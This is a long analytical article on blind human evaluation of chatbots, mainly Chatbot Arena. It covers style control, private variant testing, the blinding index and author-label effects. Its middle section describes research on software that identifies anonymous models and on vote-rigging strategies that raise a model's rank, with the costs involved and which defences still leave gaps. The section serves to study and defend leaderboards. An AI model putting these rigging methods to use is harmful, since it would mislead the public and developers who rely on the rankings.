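Several models can share a rank. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, presumably because it used less formatting than its rivals but was not unusually brief. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so the two corrections overlap. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

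Style control works best when it corrects for a general preference, such as a liking for long answers with headings. It is less suited to search. Arena found that style has different effects there, and in August 2025 it went back to the ordinary formula while it studied them.

Chatbot Arena's rating formula cannot remove votes that people cast because they recognised a model. Suppose two models are equally good, but 5% of voters recognise one of them and always choose it. That model wins 52.5% of the votes, which puts it about 17 Elo points ahead. The formula has no variable for recognition, so it counts the extra wins as part of the model's strength.

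Measuring more style features would not solve this, even if voters recognise models entirely by their formatting, because each γ applies to every model. If heavy use of headings gave away two models, one that voters like and one that they dislike, the headings would help the first and hurt the second. The shared weight could then be close to zero while both scores remained wrong. To correct for recognition, the analyst would need to know which voters had recognised which answers. Arena could ask a random sample of voters to guess the models just before it reveals them.

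Even a small group of such voters could matter. In a test described in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), the researchers replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones to imitate users who don't care about the result. Two of the three models they examined moved by five places. Random votes at least favour no particular model, unlike votes based on recognition. According to the same paper, no studies had yet described what motivates an average user of such a site. Some users may also have a reason to cheat, and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examines how they could rig votes using software that identifies the models.

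### Who is blind, and to what

Even with names hidden from voters, a company could test many versions of a model in the arena, see how each scored, and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the arena, argued that this gave some companies an unfair advantage. They found 27 private models from Meta in the arena shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

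| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Neither model's name | Both names, or a code name |
| Company testing a model | Which versions are its own | Its own versions' scores |
| Arena | Both names | All scores |
| Public | Neither model's name | Scores of listed models |

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because the top scorer has usually had some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap is about what the loyal 5% of voters would produce in the earlier example.

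Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can see both scores can publish whichever came out higher by chance.

The more useful disagreement is about how much luck can add to a score. Singh and colleagues' simulations showed a gain of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 or 20 versions. Arena objected that this result depended on how much variation between versions they had assumed. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. A rough calculation for equally good versions gives a similar figure: with 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 50 would be rated about 14 points too high. With only 1,000 votes each, the current minimum, the highest-scoring of 27 would be rated about 22 points too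 high.

New votes correct for luck, but a version that really is better at pleasing arena voters will keep its advantage. Arena sees this as a benefit of testing, since it helps companies find their best models. That is reasonable if voters choose the better answer, but less so if they are partly responding to length, confidence or a familiar style.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Arena pointed out that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. But it also promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions at once, which suggests the earlier rules had left this unclear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in the months they studied.

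The public can be misled about a model's identity even when its name is on the leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored highly in the arena, but the version tested was not the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Although voters had not seen the model's name, readers of the leaderboard had good reason to think they knew which model had earned the score. Under its current policy, Arena will list a model before its official release only if the company confirms in writing that it is identical to the one it plans to release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

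## Software that identifies anonymous models in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena hides its models' names, but most of the models are also available elsewhere, so anyone can collect many of their answers and train software to tell them apart. Since 2024, several research teams have done this and simulated how a dishonest voter could use the software to change the ranking.

### Identifying a model by its word counts

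In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, researchers from Google and four universities, some of them members of the Arena team, collected answers from 22 models to eight types of prompt. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. For every combination of prompt and model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate that model's answers from a mixture of the others', using only how often each word appeared. Half of the answers came from the target model, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

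On everyday English prompts, the classifier was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models with published figures. Using only the number of words in an answer gave the right result 67% to 78% of the time.

Word counts can identify a model because they combine many weak clues. Suppose a certain word appears in 60% of one model's answers to a question and in 30% of another's. Seeing that word makes the first model twice as likely as the second. If words occurred independently, five such words would make it 32 times as likely, or 97% certain. Real words tend to occur together, so each one adds less, but a long answer contains far more than five clues. Giving every model the same question also removes differences in topic, so most of the remaining variation comes from how each model writes.

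Accuracy was generally higher for maths, coding and requests for harmful material, and for languages such as Spanish and Chinese. Models may lay out calculations and refuse requests in especially consistent ways. The paper's headline figure, accuracy above 95% for most models, comes from the most revealing prompts.

That figure overstates how easy it is to find a model in the arena. The researchers' voting data covered 129 models, so any one of them would appear in about 155 of 10,000 random battles. Software with a 5% error rate would find about 147 of these but wrongly flag about 490 others, so more than three quarters of the battles it flagged would not include the model.

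The classifier also had the advantage of being trained on other answers to the same prompt. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested software on questions that were absent from its training data. Each test pair contained one answer from the target model, and the software had to pick it out. Classifying by word counts worked less well here, so Cho and Kim trained a small language model as a detector. They made its training harder by including answers from another model that they had trained to imitate the target.

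The table compares word counts with InterPol on questions from real arena users. The first column averages over eleven other models, most of them smaller or older. The second uses a close relative of the target (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and the third uses seven models with similar arena scores. Each cell gives the accuracy of word counts first and InterPol second.

| Target model | Eleven other models | Close relative | Similarly ranked rivals |
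|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71%, 91% | 69%, 74% | 77%, 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89%, 100% | 82%, 100% | 67%, 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85%, 95% | 64%, 92% | 76%, 99% |

Models from the same family are usually harder to tell apart, but InterPol separated the Gemini models and the Claude models well. It had trouble distinguishing GPT-4o from GPT-4o-mini, where a general-purpose language model did better (87%) after seeing a few labelled examples. When Cho and Kim removed the questions and left only the answers, InterPol's accuracy was still between 88% and 99%, so it was detecting something in the writing itself and not just how well each answer fitted its question.

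*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) and *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) report that anonymous models in image arenas can also be identified from the images they produce. The later paper considers sites that choose the prompts themselves, where a manipulator cannot pick a prompt that would reveal the model.

These accuracy figures don't measure how often people recognise a model. An ordinary voter hasn't studied thousands of labelled answers and doesn't count words.

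### From identification to a higher rank

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulated what a manipulator could do with such software, using about 1.7 million past arena votes. The manipulator entered random battles, voted for the target model when the software detected it, and otherwise did not vote. The software was right 95% of the time.

| Target model | Change in rank | Votes for the target | Battles entered |
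|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

According to the paper's summary, changing the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes. The number of battles gives a better idea of the effort. At the rate Chen and colleagues recorded for the summer of 2024, all of Arena's users together would take about a week to complete 45,000 battles.

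The vote counts are probably too low as well. They stay at about 1.5% of the battles entered, which is roughly how often the target would appear, so they seem to leave out votes cast when the software mistakes another model for the target. Including these would roughly quadruple the totals. Most of the extra votes would go to other models roughly at random and barely help the target, but they would give the site more suspicious behaviour to notice.

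Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tried to make manipulation more efficient. The site has more than 190 models, and any one of them appears in only about 1% of battles, so a manipulator who votes only when the target model appears has few chances to help it. Their simulated manipulator identified both models in every battle and cast the vote that would help the target most.

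Votes on other models can help the target because the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, that model's score falls and the target may overtake it. These votes can also change the target's own score. If the target has often beaten model C, a vote that raises C's score also raises the target's, because those earlier wins now count as wins over a stronger model.

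In one demonstration, about 27,000 manipulated votes raised Microsoft's Phi-3-small model by 15 places, while the same number of ordinary votes raised it by one. In tests on six models, with the models' names known and 20,000 new votes, this strategy raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only in battles that included the target. It raised the target by at least five places even when the target never appeared in the new battles.

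The gains were smaller under realistic conditions. Min and colleagues built a ranking of 25 models from about 23,000 votes and used software to identify the models. On new questions, the software picked the right model out of the 25 about 79% of the time. A manipulator with access to past voting records gained five places on average, and one who could see only the public scores gained three. When the ranking was corrected for answer length, manipulation still gained four places on average.

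A better detector matters most for models far down the ranking. In simulations by Cho and Kim, moving a Llama 4 model from 45th to first took 64,700 battles with InterPol and 85,200 with word counts. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first took 22,200 with either detector. Voting against the three leading models as well as for o3 helped much more than changing the detector, reducing the number of battles from 45,800 to 22,200.

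The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used a public set of about 100,000 arena votes on 55 models. Up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. The models that were easiest to move had many others just above them, so a small change in score can move such a model past several of them.

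Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort needed to manipulate a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes it already has. Arena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of the total would mean about 100,000 manipulated votes instead of 2,000. Its search and coding leaderboards are much closer in size to the data they tested, so they are easier to manipulate. Their main results assume that the manipulator knows which models are in each battle. Their methods identified models with downloadable weights with over 80% precision, but models available only through a company's service with only about 40% to 50%.

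All of these manipulations took place on copies of old data, so they show only that rigging is possible. When the Google and university researchers wrote their paper, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because a manipulator would try to look like an ordinary voter.

### What the defences add to the cost

Arena had some protections before these studies, including bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on further defences. By the time they published *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

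They compared defences using a simple formula:

total cost = (accounts needed × cost per account) + (actions × cost per action) + cost of the detector

An action is a battle or a vote. The researchers estimated that collecting enough answers to train their detector cost at most $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. On a site with no defences, this would be almost the only cost to a manipulator. Most defences try to raise the other two costs.

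| Defence | What it adds to the cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Login | An email address, phone number or social media profile for every account | Groups of people with real accounts |
| Limit on actions per account | More accounts for the same number of battles | Manipulation spread over many accounts |
| CAPTCHA for each action | A small cost every time | Manipulators willing to pay it |
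| Little or no weight for repeated prompts | About $2.20 for each new prompt | Software that works on new questions |
| Detection of unusual voters | The effort of imitating ordinary voters | Accounts that cast few votes |

Logins and limits work best together. If each account could enter 100 battles, the 45,000 battles needed to move Gemini into first place would require 450 accounts. But a strict limit would also restrict Arena's most active honest users, and a login might discourage people or change how they behave once they are no longer anonymous.

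Discounting repeated prompts looks less promising now that the detectors built by Min and colleagues and by Cho and Kim work on questions they have not seen before. When each prompt needed its own classifier, at $2.20 each, 45,000 new prompts would have cost $99,000. These detectors remove most of that extra cost.

Arena can look for unusual voters by calculating how likely a person's votes would be if they shared ordinary users' preferences, then flagging anyone whose votes are too unlikely compared with those of simulated honest voters. In the researchers' tests, this method caught manipulators who voted at random when the target model was absent, but it missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Most people also vote too rarely for their votes to reveal much. The 1% threshold used in the tests would flag about one honest voter in a hundred by chance.

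The researchers' defence against manipulators who copy the public ranking to look like normal voters was to publish slightly inaccurate scores. The manipulators would then repeat the errors in their votes, which would expose them. Adding more noise made manipulators easier to catch but moved more models out of their proper places, which is a serious drawback for a leaderboard meant to rank models accurately.

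Arena could also filter votes without judging the voters. Min and colleagues tried discarding wins by the weaker model when past votes gave the stronger one more than a 70% chance of winning. This reduced the gain from their strategy from about ten places to six or seven. But honest voters sometimes prefer the weaker model, and removing their votes would exaggerate the gap between the models. A simpler check flagged users who kept giving the same response, such as repeatedly declining to vote. This removed about 80% of the gain from the strategy of waiting for the target, though users could avoid detection by varying their responses.

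Fleisig and colleagues suggest that sites stop people from viewing many battles without voting, and look for accounts whose votes consistently help one model. They also describe a weakness that better blinding would not fix. Someone who knows that a model is unusually good in one language can help it by writing all their prompts in that language and voting honestly, without knowing which model is which. In the paper's simulations, this raised some models by up to 15 places. Giving groups of similar prompts equal weight in the ranking might help, although the choice of groups would also affect the result.

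### Two votes out of 57,000

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody tries to rig it. *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and IBM asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the top model. They could not test every combination of votes, so they developed a fast way to estimate which votes mattered most. They then removed those votes and recalculated the ranking to check the result.

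On most platforms, removing less than 0.3% of the votes changed which model ranked first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. On one, removing two of more than 57,000 votes was enough. The top rank was much harder to change on a platform that used expert raters and better prompts, where the researchers had to remove 83 of 2,575 votes, or about 3%. With the same method, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in historical basketball data.

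The researchers removed the two most influential votes, but removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied, which is a good reason to report a shared first place. The test also differs from the simulated attacks, because a manipulator can add votes but cannot delete other people's.

Many of the influential votes looked like mistakes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in some cases one answer seemed clearly better but the user had chosen the other. The person may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. A voter who recognised a favourite model could leave the same record. The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are, which could reduce the influence of careless votes. It would probably help less with votes for a recognised favourite, since those voters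 may feel very confident.

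## Whether people recognise models by their style

Software can often identify which model wrote an anonymous answer, but a voter can rely only on their own experience of reading chatbots. That experience might help them tell AI writing from human writing, which matters when raters compare a model with a person, as in WebGPT's Reddit comparison. In an arena, both answers come from AI, so a voter would have to tell one model from another. Researchers have often tested whether people can spot AI writing, but there is little research on whether they can tell GPT from Claude.

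### Telling AI text from human text

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines and half from AI models. Each AI article had the same title, subtitle and approximate length as a human one, so readers could not identify it by its topic. The readers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence, highlighted clues and explained their answer in a paragraph. They never learned which articles they had mislabelled.

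Four of the readers didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. On the first batch they caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is barely better than chance. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five readers who often used language models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Across all five batches, a majority vote of these five was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

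Lucky selection is unlikely to explain the five people's high scores, though the group is small. The researchers noticed the first person because of a nearly perfect score, but they recruited the other four for having a similar background, and all four did about as well.

The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, for example a habit of listing exactly three things. Other clues were faultless grammar, safe, unsurprising ideas, and quotations in which every expert sounds the same. Inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines.

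Even an experienced reader can fail when a model's style changes. One of the five recognised at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as AI-written, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues the readers had listed, the same reader recognised none of its articles.

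Crowd workers do much worse. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which of two texts was human and which was AI. The workers were right 50% of the time on both rephrased encyclopedia introductions and persuasive paragraphs, and 57% of the time on news summaries. The researchers concluded that the workers couldn't tell the texts apart, but with 1,800 judgments for each kind of text, the result on summaries is unlikely to be luck. The summaries averaged only about 40 words and the persuasive paragraphs about 240, so they offered fewer clues than a full article.

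Larger groups have done no better with more recent models. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human writing from that of six models. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people judged whether the teammates they had just worked with in a text chat were human. Their score was equivalent to being right about 52% of the time.

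Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above chance. The review slightly understates people's ability to spot AI text because it used the number of readers as the sample size, regardless of how many texts each one judged. In one study, two readers identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the review's method could not count this as clearly above chance with only two readers. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), a study of how well people can do at best, 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages.

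These results are consistent if most people are poor at spotting AI text and frequent users are often good at it. Brief training doesn't seem to replace frequent use. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Professional raters and regular arena voters read a lot of AI text, so the performance of typical crowd workers is probably a poor guide to what they would notice.

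It also matters whether people are looking for AI. One study in Ramos's review had women chat with a partner who was sometimes a person and sometimes a machine. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. The study had only 21 participants, but it suggests that people who can recognise a style may not do so while concentrating on something else, such as which answer is more useful.

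### Telling one model from another

Someone who is good at spotting AI writing may still be unable to say which AI wrote it, because different models share many habits. One reader in Russell and colleagues' study noticed that AI articles kept using the same names. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, so seeing either name is a good reason to suspect AI but hardly helps a reader tell the two models apart.

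The experienced readers' results on Claude support the same conclusion. Four of them had never used Claude, yet three of the four identified at least 97% of its articles as AI-written, presumably because Claude wrote enough like ChatGPT. The fourth relied more on particular words, identified 80%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. This reader may have known ChatGPT's vocabulary as well as AI style in general. The experiment doesn't show whether this is so, because readers didn't have to name a model.

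According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart themselves, compared with 50% for guessing. This is one of the few figures for how well people can do this. The classifier they built in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* could pick the right model out of five 97% of the time. The announcement doesn't include the number of texts or explain how the researchers tested themselves. Most voters would probably do no better without practice, since the researchers were studying exactly these differences.

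A small public game gives a more optimistic estimate. In *Are LMARENA.ai Scores Skewed by Industry Insiders?*, Samuel Müller (2025) suspected that employees of AI companies might recognise their employers' models in the arena and vote for them. To see how easy this would be, Müller wrote a game with answers from Grok-2, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Players match up two answers from each model in the easy version, and name all three models from one answer each in the hard version. Random guessing would succeed in about one round in six.

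Müller got 17 out of 20 rounds right in the easy version and 13 out of 20 in the hard one. Random guessing would score 13 or more only about twice in a million attempts. Some of the clues were in the tone, such as Grok's frequent use of the phrase "I'm here to help". Others were technical. Gemini marked mathematical formulas with dollar signs while the other two models used backslashes, and it sometimes wrote code in JavaScript where they used Python. A site that renders formulas would hide the dollar signs but not the programming language.

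These results come from one player, who had also designed the game and written the questions. Just before trying the hard version, Müller had seen 20 rounds of answers with the names revealed, and knew that only three models were possible, while an arena voter faces well over a hundred. The game shows that a motivated person can quickly learn to tell a few models apart. This is relevant to employees who read their own model's answers all day, but it doesn't show that they vote in large numbers. As an illustration, Müller calculated that if half of OpenAI's roughly 2,000 employees voted once a day for a year, they would account for more than 10% of the arena's votes.

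ModelGuessr's *Which AI wrote this?* describes a newer game that could provide better evidence. Players match unnamed answers to models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and can tag the features that influenced them, such as hedging or heavy use of lists. The site publishes a table of the guesses, showing which models people confuse. Its players chose to practise recognising models, so they would still be a poor sample of ordinary voters.

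There is very little evidence on whether people can name models, only an informal figure from a group of researchers and one person's score at a homemade game. No one appears to have published a controlled test with ordinary raters. The study of physicians who used OpenEvidence is only indirect evidence, because it compared users with non-users and didn't ask anyone to guess the model.

AI models are much better at recognising models by their style than people seem to be, and their mistakes suggest what a human reader might get wrong. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked several models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it never identified the exact model when a text came from one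 of the 24 models released in 2026, and usually chose an older model from the same company. The three best detectors also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. If people make similar mistakes, a voter who favours Claude's style would sometimes vote for Kimi instead.

### The blinding index

Clinical researchers check blinding by asking patients or doctors which treatment they think each patient received. A common way to summarise the guesses is the Bang blinding index, introduced in 2004:

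blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses

"Don't know" answers count toward the total but not as right or wrong. The index runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. Random guessing between two options gives about 0.

Suppose 100 raters see two answers and say which one Claude wrote. If 50 are right, 30 are wrong and 20 are unsure, the index is (50 − 30) / 100 = 0.20. If 30 raters guessed wrong, about 30 others probably guessed right by luck, which leaves about 20 who knew. If the 20 unsure raters had to guess and split evenly, 60 would be right and 40 wrong, and the index would still be 0.20.

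Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list two informal limits for acceptable blinding, a strict one of 0.2 and a looser one of 0.3. The example falls on the strict limit, and *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a review of acupuncture trials, would classify it as unblinded. But with 100 raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.37, so the true value could be close to random guessing or above both limits. Reporting the interval makes more sense than declaring that blinding passed or failed.

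In one of Muñoz Laguna and colleagues' examples, a trial published in 2023, cardiologists guessed whether AI or a sonographer (a specialist in ultrasound scans) had made an initial interpretation. For the AI's work, 557 guesses were right, 427 were wrong and 756 were "don't know", which gives an index of 0.07. The index for the sonographers' work was 0.09. The cardiologists did only slightly better than chance, and the large sample makes the estimate fairly precise.

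The share of "don't know" answers depends partly on how the question is asked. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) report in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* that 29% of patients at one site of a heart trial gave this answer, compared with 72% at another. If unsure people have some idea but prefer not to commit, a form that encourages "don't know" will make the blinding look better than it is. Petroff and colleagues recommend leaving the option out.

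Researchers also need to calculate the index for each group. In an acupuncture trial that both papers discuss, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, giving an index of 1. Of the 21 patients who received the sham treatment, 19 also thought it was real, giving an index of −0.81. The first index alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely, but nearly everyone in both groups believed they had received real acupuncture. Raters who credited Claude with every good answer would produce a similar pattern, with a high index on Claude's answers and a negative one on good answers by other models.

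The formula works only when raters choose between two options. If they guess at random among three models, they will be right a third of the time and wrong two thirds of the time, so the index will be −0.33 even though nobody is being misled. An arena could avoid this by telling raters that one of the two answers came from a certain model and asking which.

### Why guesses after a vote are hard to read

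Asking for the guess after the vote prevents the question from influencing the vote, but the vote can then influence the guess. Suppose raters have no idea which model wrote either answer, and choose Claude's 60% of the time because it is better. They also believe that Claude is the best model, so they all guess that the answer they chose was Claude's. They will be right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, which gives an index of 0.20, as in the earlier example, although nobody recognised either model and no vote was biased.

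Raters who recognised Claude and voted for it out of loyalty could produce the same figures. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients who feel better conclude that they must have received the drug. Petroff and colleagues therefore recommend asking patients which treatment they think they received before it has had time to work. Raters can't be asked early in the same way, because they learn an answer's style and its quality by reading the same words.

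Asking raters to guess the source before they give a preference doesn't show whether the guess influenced the preference either. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, workers guessed which text was written by a person and then said which they preferred. Their guesses were close to chance but were statistically related to their preferences. Some workers may have preferred a text because they thought a person wrote it, while others may have thought so because they liked the text.

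Asking raters to explain their guesses might help, since "it puts spaces around its dashes" is better evidence of recognition than "it was the smarter answer". But explanations aren't always reliable. Petroff and colleagues found that patients sometimes described a guess as definite information. Showing the same answers to a separate group who guess but don't vote would be cleaner, because their guesses couldn't be a by-product of voting. They could still use quality as a clue, so their score would probably overstate how recognisable the style is.

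### How much partial recognition changes a score

The label term introduced at the start gives a rough idea of how much these guesses could shift a ranking. In that example, model A won 60% of the votes against an equally good model B because of its famous name, a lead of about 70 Elo points.

Now suppose the names are hidden, but 30% of voters recognise A and respond as if they had seen its name. The other 70% split evenly:

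A's share = 0.30 × 59.9% + 0.70 × 50% = 53.0%

A split of 53 to 47 corresponds to about 21 Elo points. The 30% is an assumption, but it is plausible, because someone who recognised the model in 30% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest would be right 65% of the time, which is the middle of the range that the Carnegie Mellon researchers achieved.

Wrong guesses reduce the bias further, because a rater who mistakes B for A gives B the benefit of A's name. The last row of the table applies this to the 100 raters from the blinding index example, assuming they guessed before they voted.

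| What voters believe | A's share of votes | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees A's name | 60% | 70 |
| 30% recognise A, 70% have no idea | 53% | 21 |
| 50% guess right, 30% guess wrong, 20% are unsure | 52% | 14 |

For a label effect of this size, the lead is roughly the blinding index multiplied by 70. An index of 0.20 leaves about a fifth of the bias that visible names would cause, which could still change the order of models only a few points apart.

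The calculation assumes that a hunch about the author has as much influence as a printed name, which probably understates the benefit of blinding. It also assumes that all voters favour the same model. If some prefer Claude and others prefer GPT, their biases will partly cancel out. But a few devoted voters can matter as much as many mildly biased ones. In the earlier arena example, the 5% who always voted for their favourite gave it 17 points, nearly as much as the 30% do here.

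Recognition may also have no effect on some ratings. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people distinguished therapists' answers from AI answers well above chance, but their ability to do so was not statistically significantly related to how they rated the answers. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

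## Labels saying who wrote a text: human, AI or AI-assisted

People often guess wrong about who wrote an unlabelled text, so it is hard to tell from their guesses how much authorship matters to them. Researchers get a clearer answer by showing the same text with different author labels.

### True and false labels on the same texts

Zhu and colleagues tested labels on the pairs of human and AI texts described in the last section: rephrased encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Some Mechanical Turk workers saw the pairs without labels, some saw each text correctly marked "Human Generated" or "AI Generated", and some saw the two labels swapped. No worker could take part in more than one of these versions for the same kind of text. Each result is based on 1,800 votes.

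Without labels, workers slightly preferred the AI texts. With true labels, they preferred the human texts. With swapped labels, they preferred the AI texts by a wide margin, apparently because these were now labeled human. The researchers report that true labels increased the human texts' scores by 26% to 35%, but these are relative increases. For the rephrased introductions, the human texts' share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, or 16 percentage points.

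In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran a similar experiment on literary style. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these retellings from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the book's opening version in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people each judged five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched the named style, for a total of 2,780 votes.

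The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the blind condition, the passages were labelled only "A" and "B", and nothing in the task mentioned AI. In the open-label condition, the labels were true: "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In the counterfactual condition, the researchers swapped these labels. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time in the blind condition, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels.

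The study's headline bias of 13.7 percentage points is the difference between results with swapped and true labels, so it includes the labels' effect twice, once against GPT-4's passage and once in its favour. The table gives the same measure for both studies, using the share of votes for the text that a person actually wrote. The last column gives the label term *b* introduced at the start, which here is the advantage of a human label over an AI label. It is half the gap in log-odds between true and swapped labels.

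| Texts | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Difference in points | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 | 0.69 |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 | 0.81 |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 | 0.67 |
| Passages in Queneau's styles | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 | 0.28 |

The human label was worth about 48 Elo points for the literary passages and between 116 and 141 for the other texts. The value of 0.4 used in earlier examples falls between the two studies' estimates.

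Queneau's name complicates the literary result, because the labels compared a famous author with a commercial product as well as a person with a machine. Some of the human readers' 13.7 points may therefore reflect respect for Queneau. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested only AI judges, which had been more biased than people in the original experiment.

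### Favour for humans or aversion to AI

In both experiments, every labelled pair had one text labelled human and one labelled AI, so the same *b* could mean that people reward human authors, penalise machines, or do both. To tell these apart, researchers need ratings of single texts with and without a label.

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, collected such ratings for short advertisements and campaign messages. Ten professionals from a large consulting firm wrote some of the texts alone and others after seeing a draft by ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT-4 wrote the rest, some alone and some after being given a professional's draft. The researchers asked 1,203 people to rate texts produced in one of these four ways. Some participants were told nothing about who wrote the texts. Others saw a true label stating exactly how each text had been produced.

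Participants who were told nothing about who wrote the texts gave the AI's texts an average satisfaction rating of 5.29 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for the professionals' own texts. The human label raised satisfaction with the professionals' texts by 0.09 points and the amount people would pay for them by about 20%. The AI label and the two labels for mixed authorship had no statistically significant effect. Telling participants who wrote each text narrowed the AI's lead in satisfaction from 0.36 points to about 0.22.

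A third group learned at the start that professionals and ChatGPT-4 had written the texts, but not who had written which. They rated the professionals' texts no higher than the uninformed group did. The human label therefore seems to have raised ratings only when people could connect it to a particular text.

The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. The AI label changed satisfaction by −0.05 points, with a plausible range of roughly −0.16 to 0.06, so the aversion to AI could still be as large as the favour for humans. The results on willingness to pay are more convincing because the AI label's estimated effect was only about −1%.

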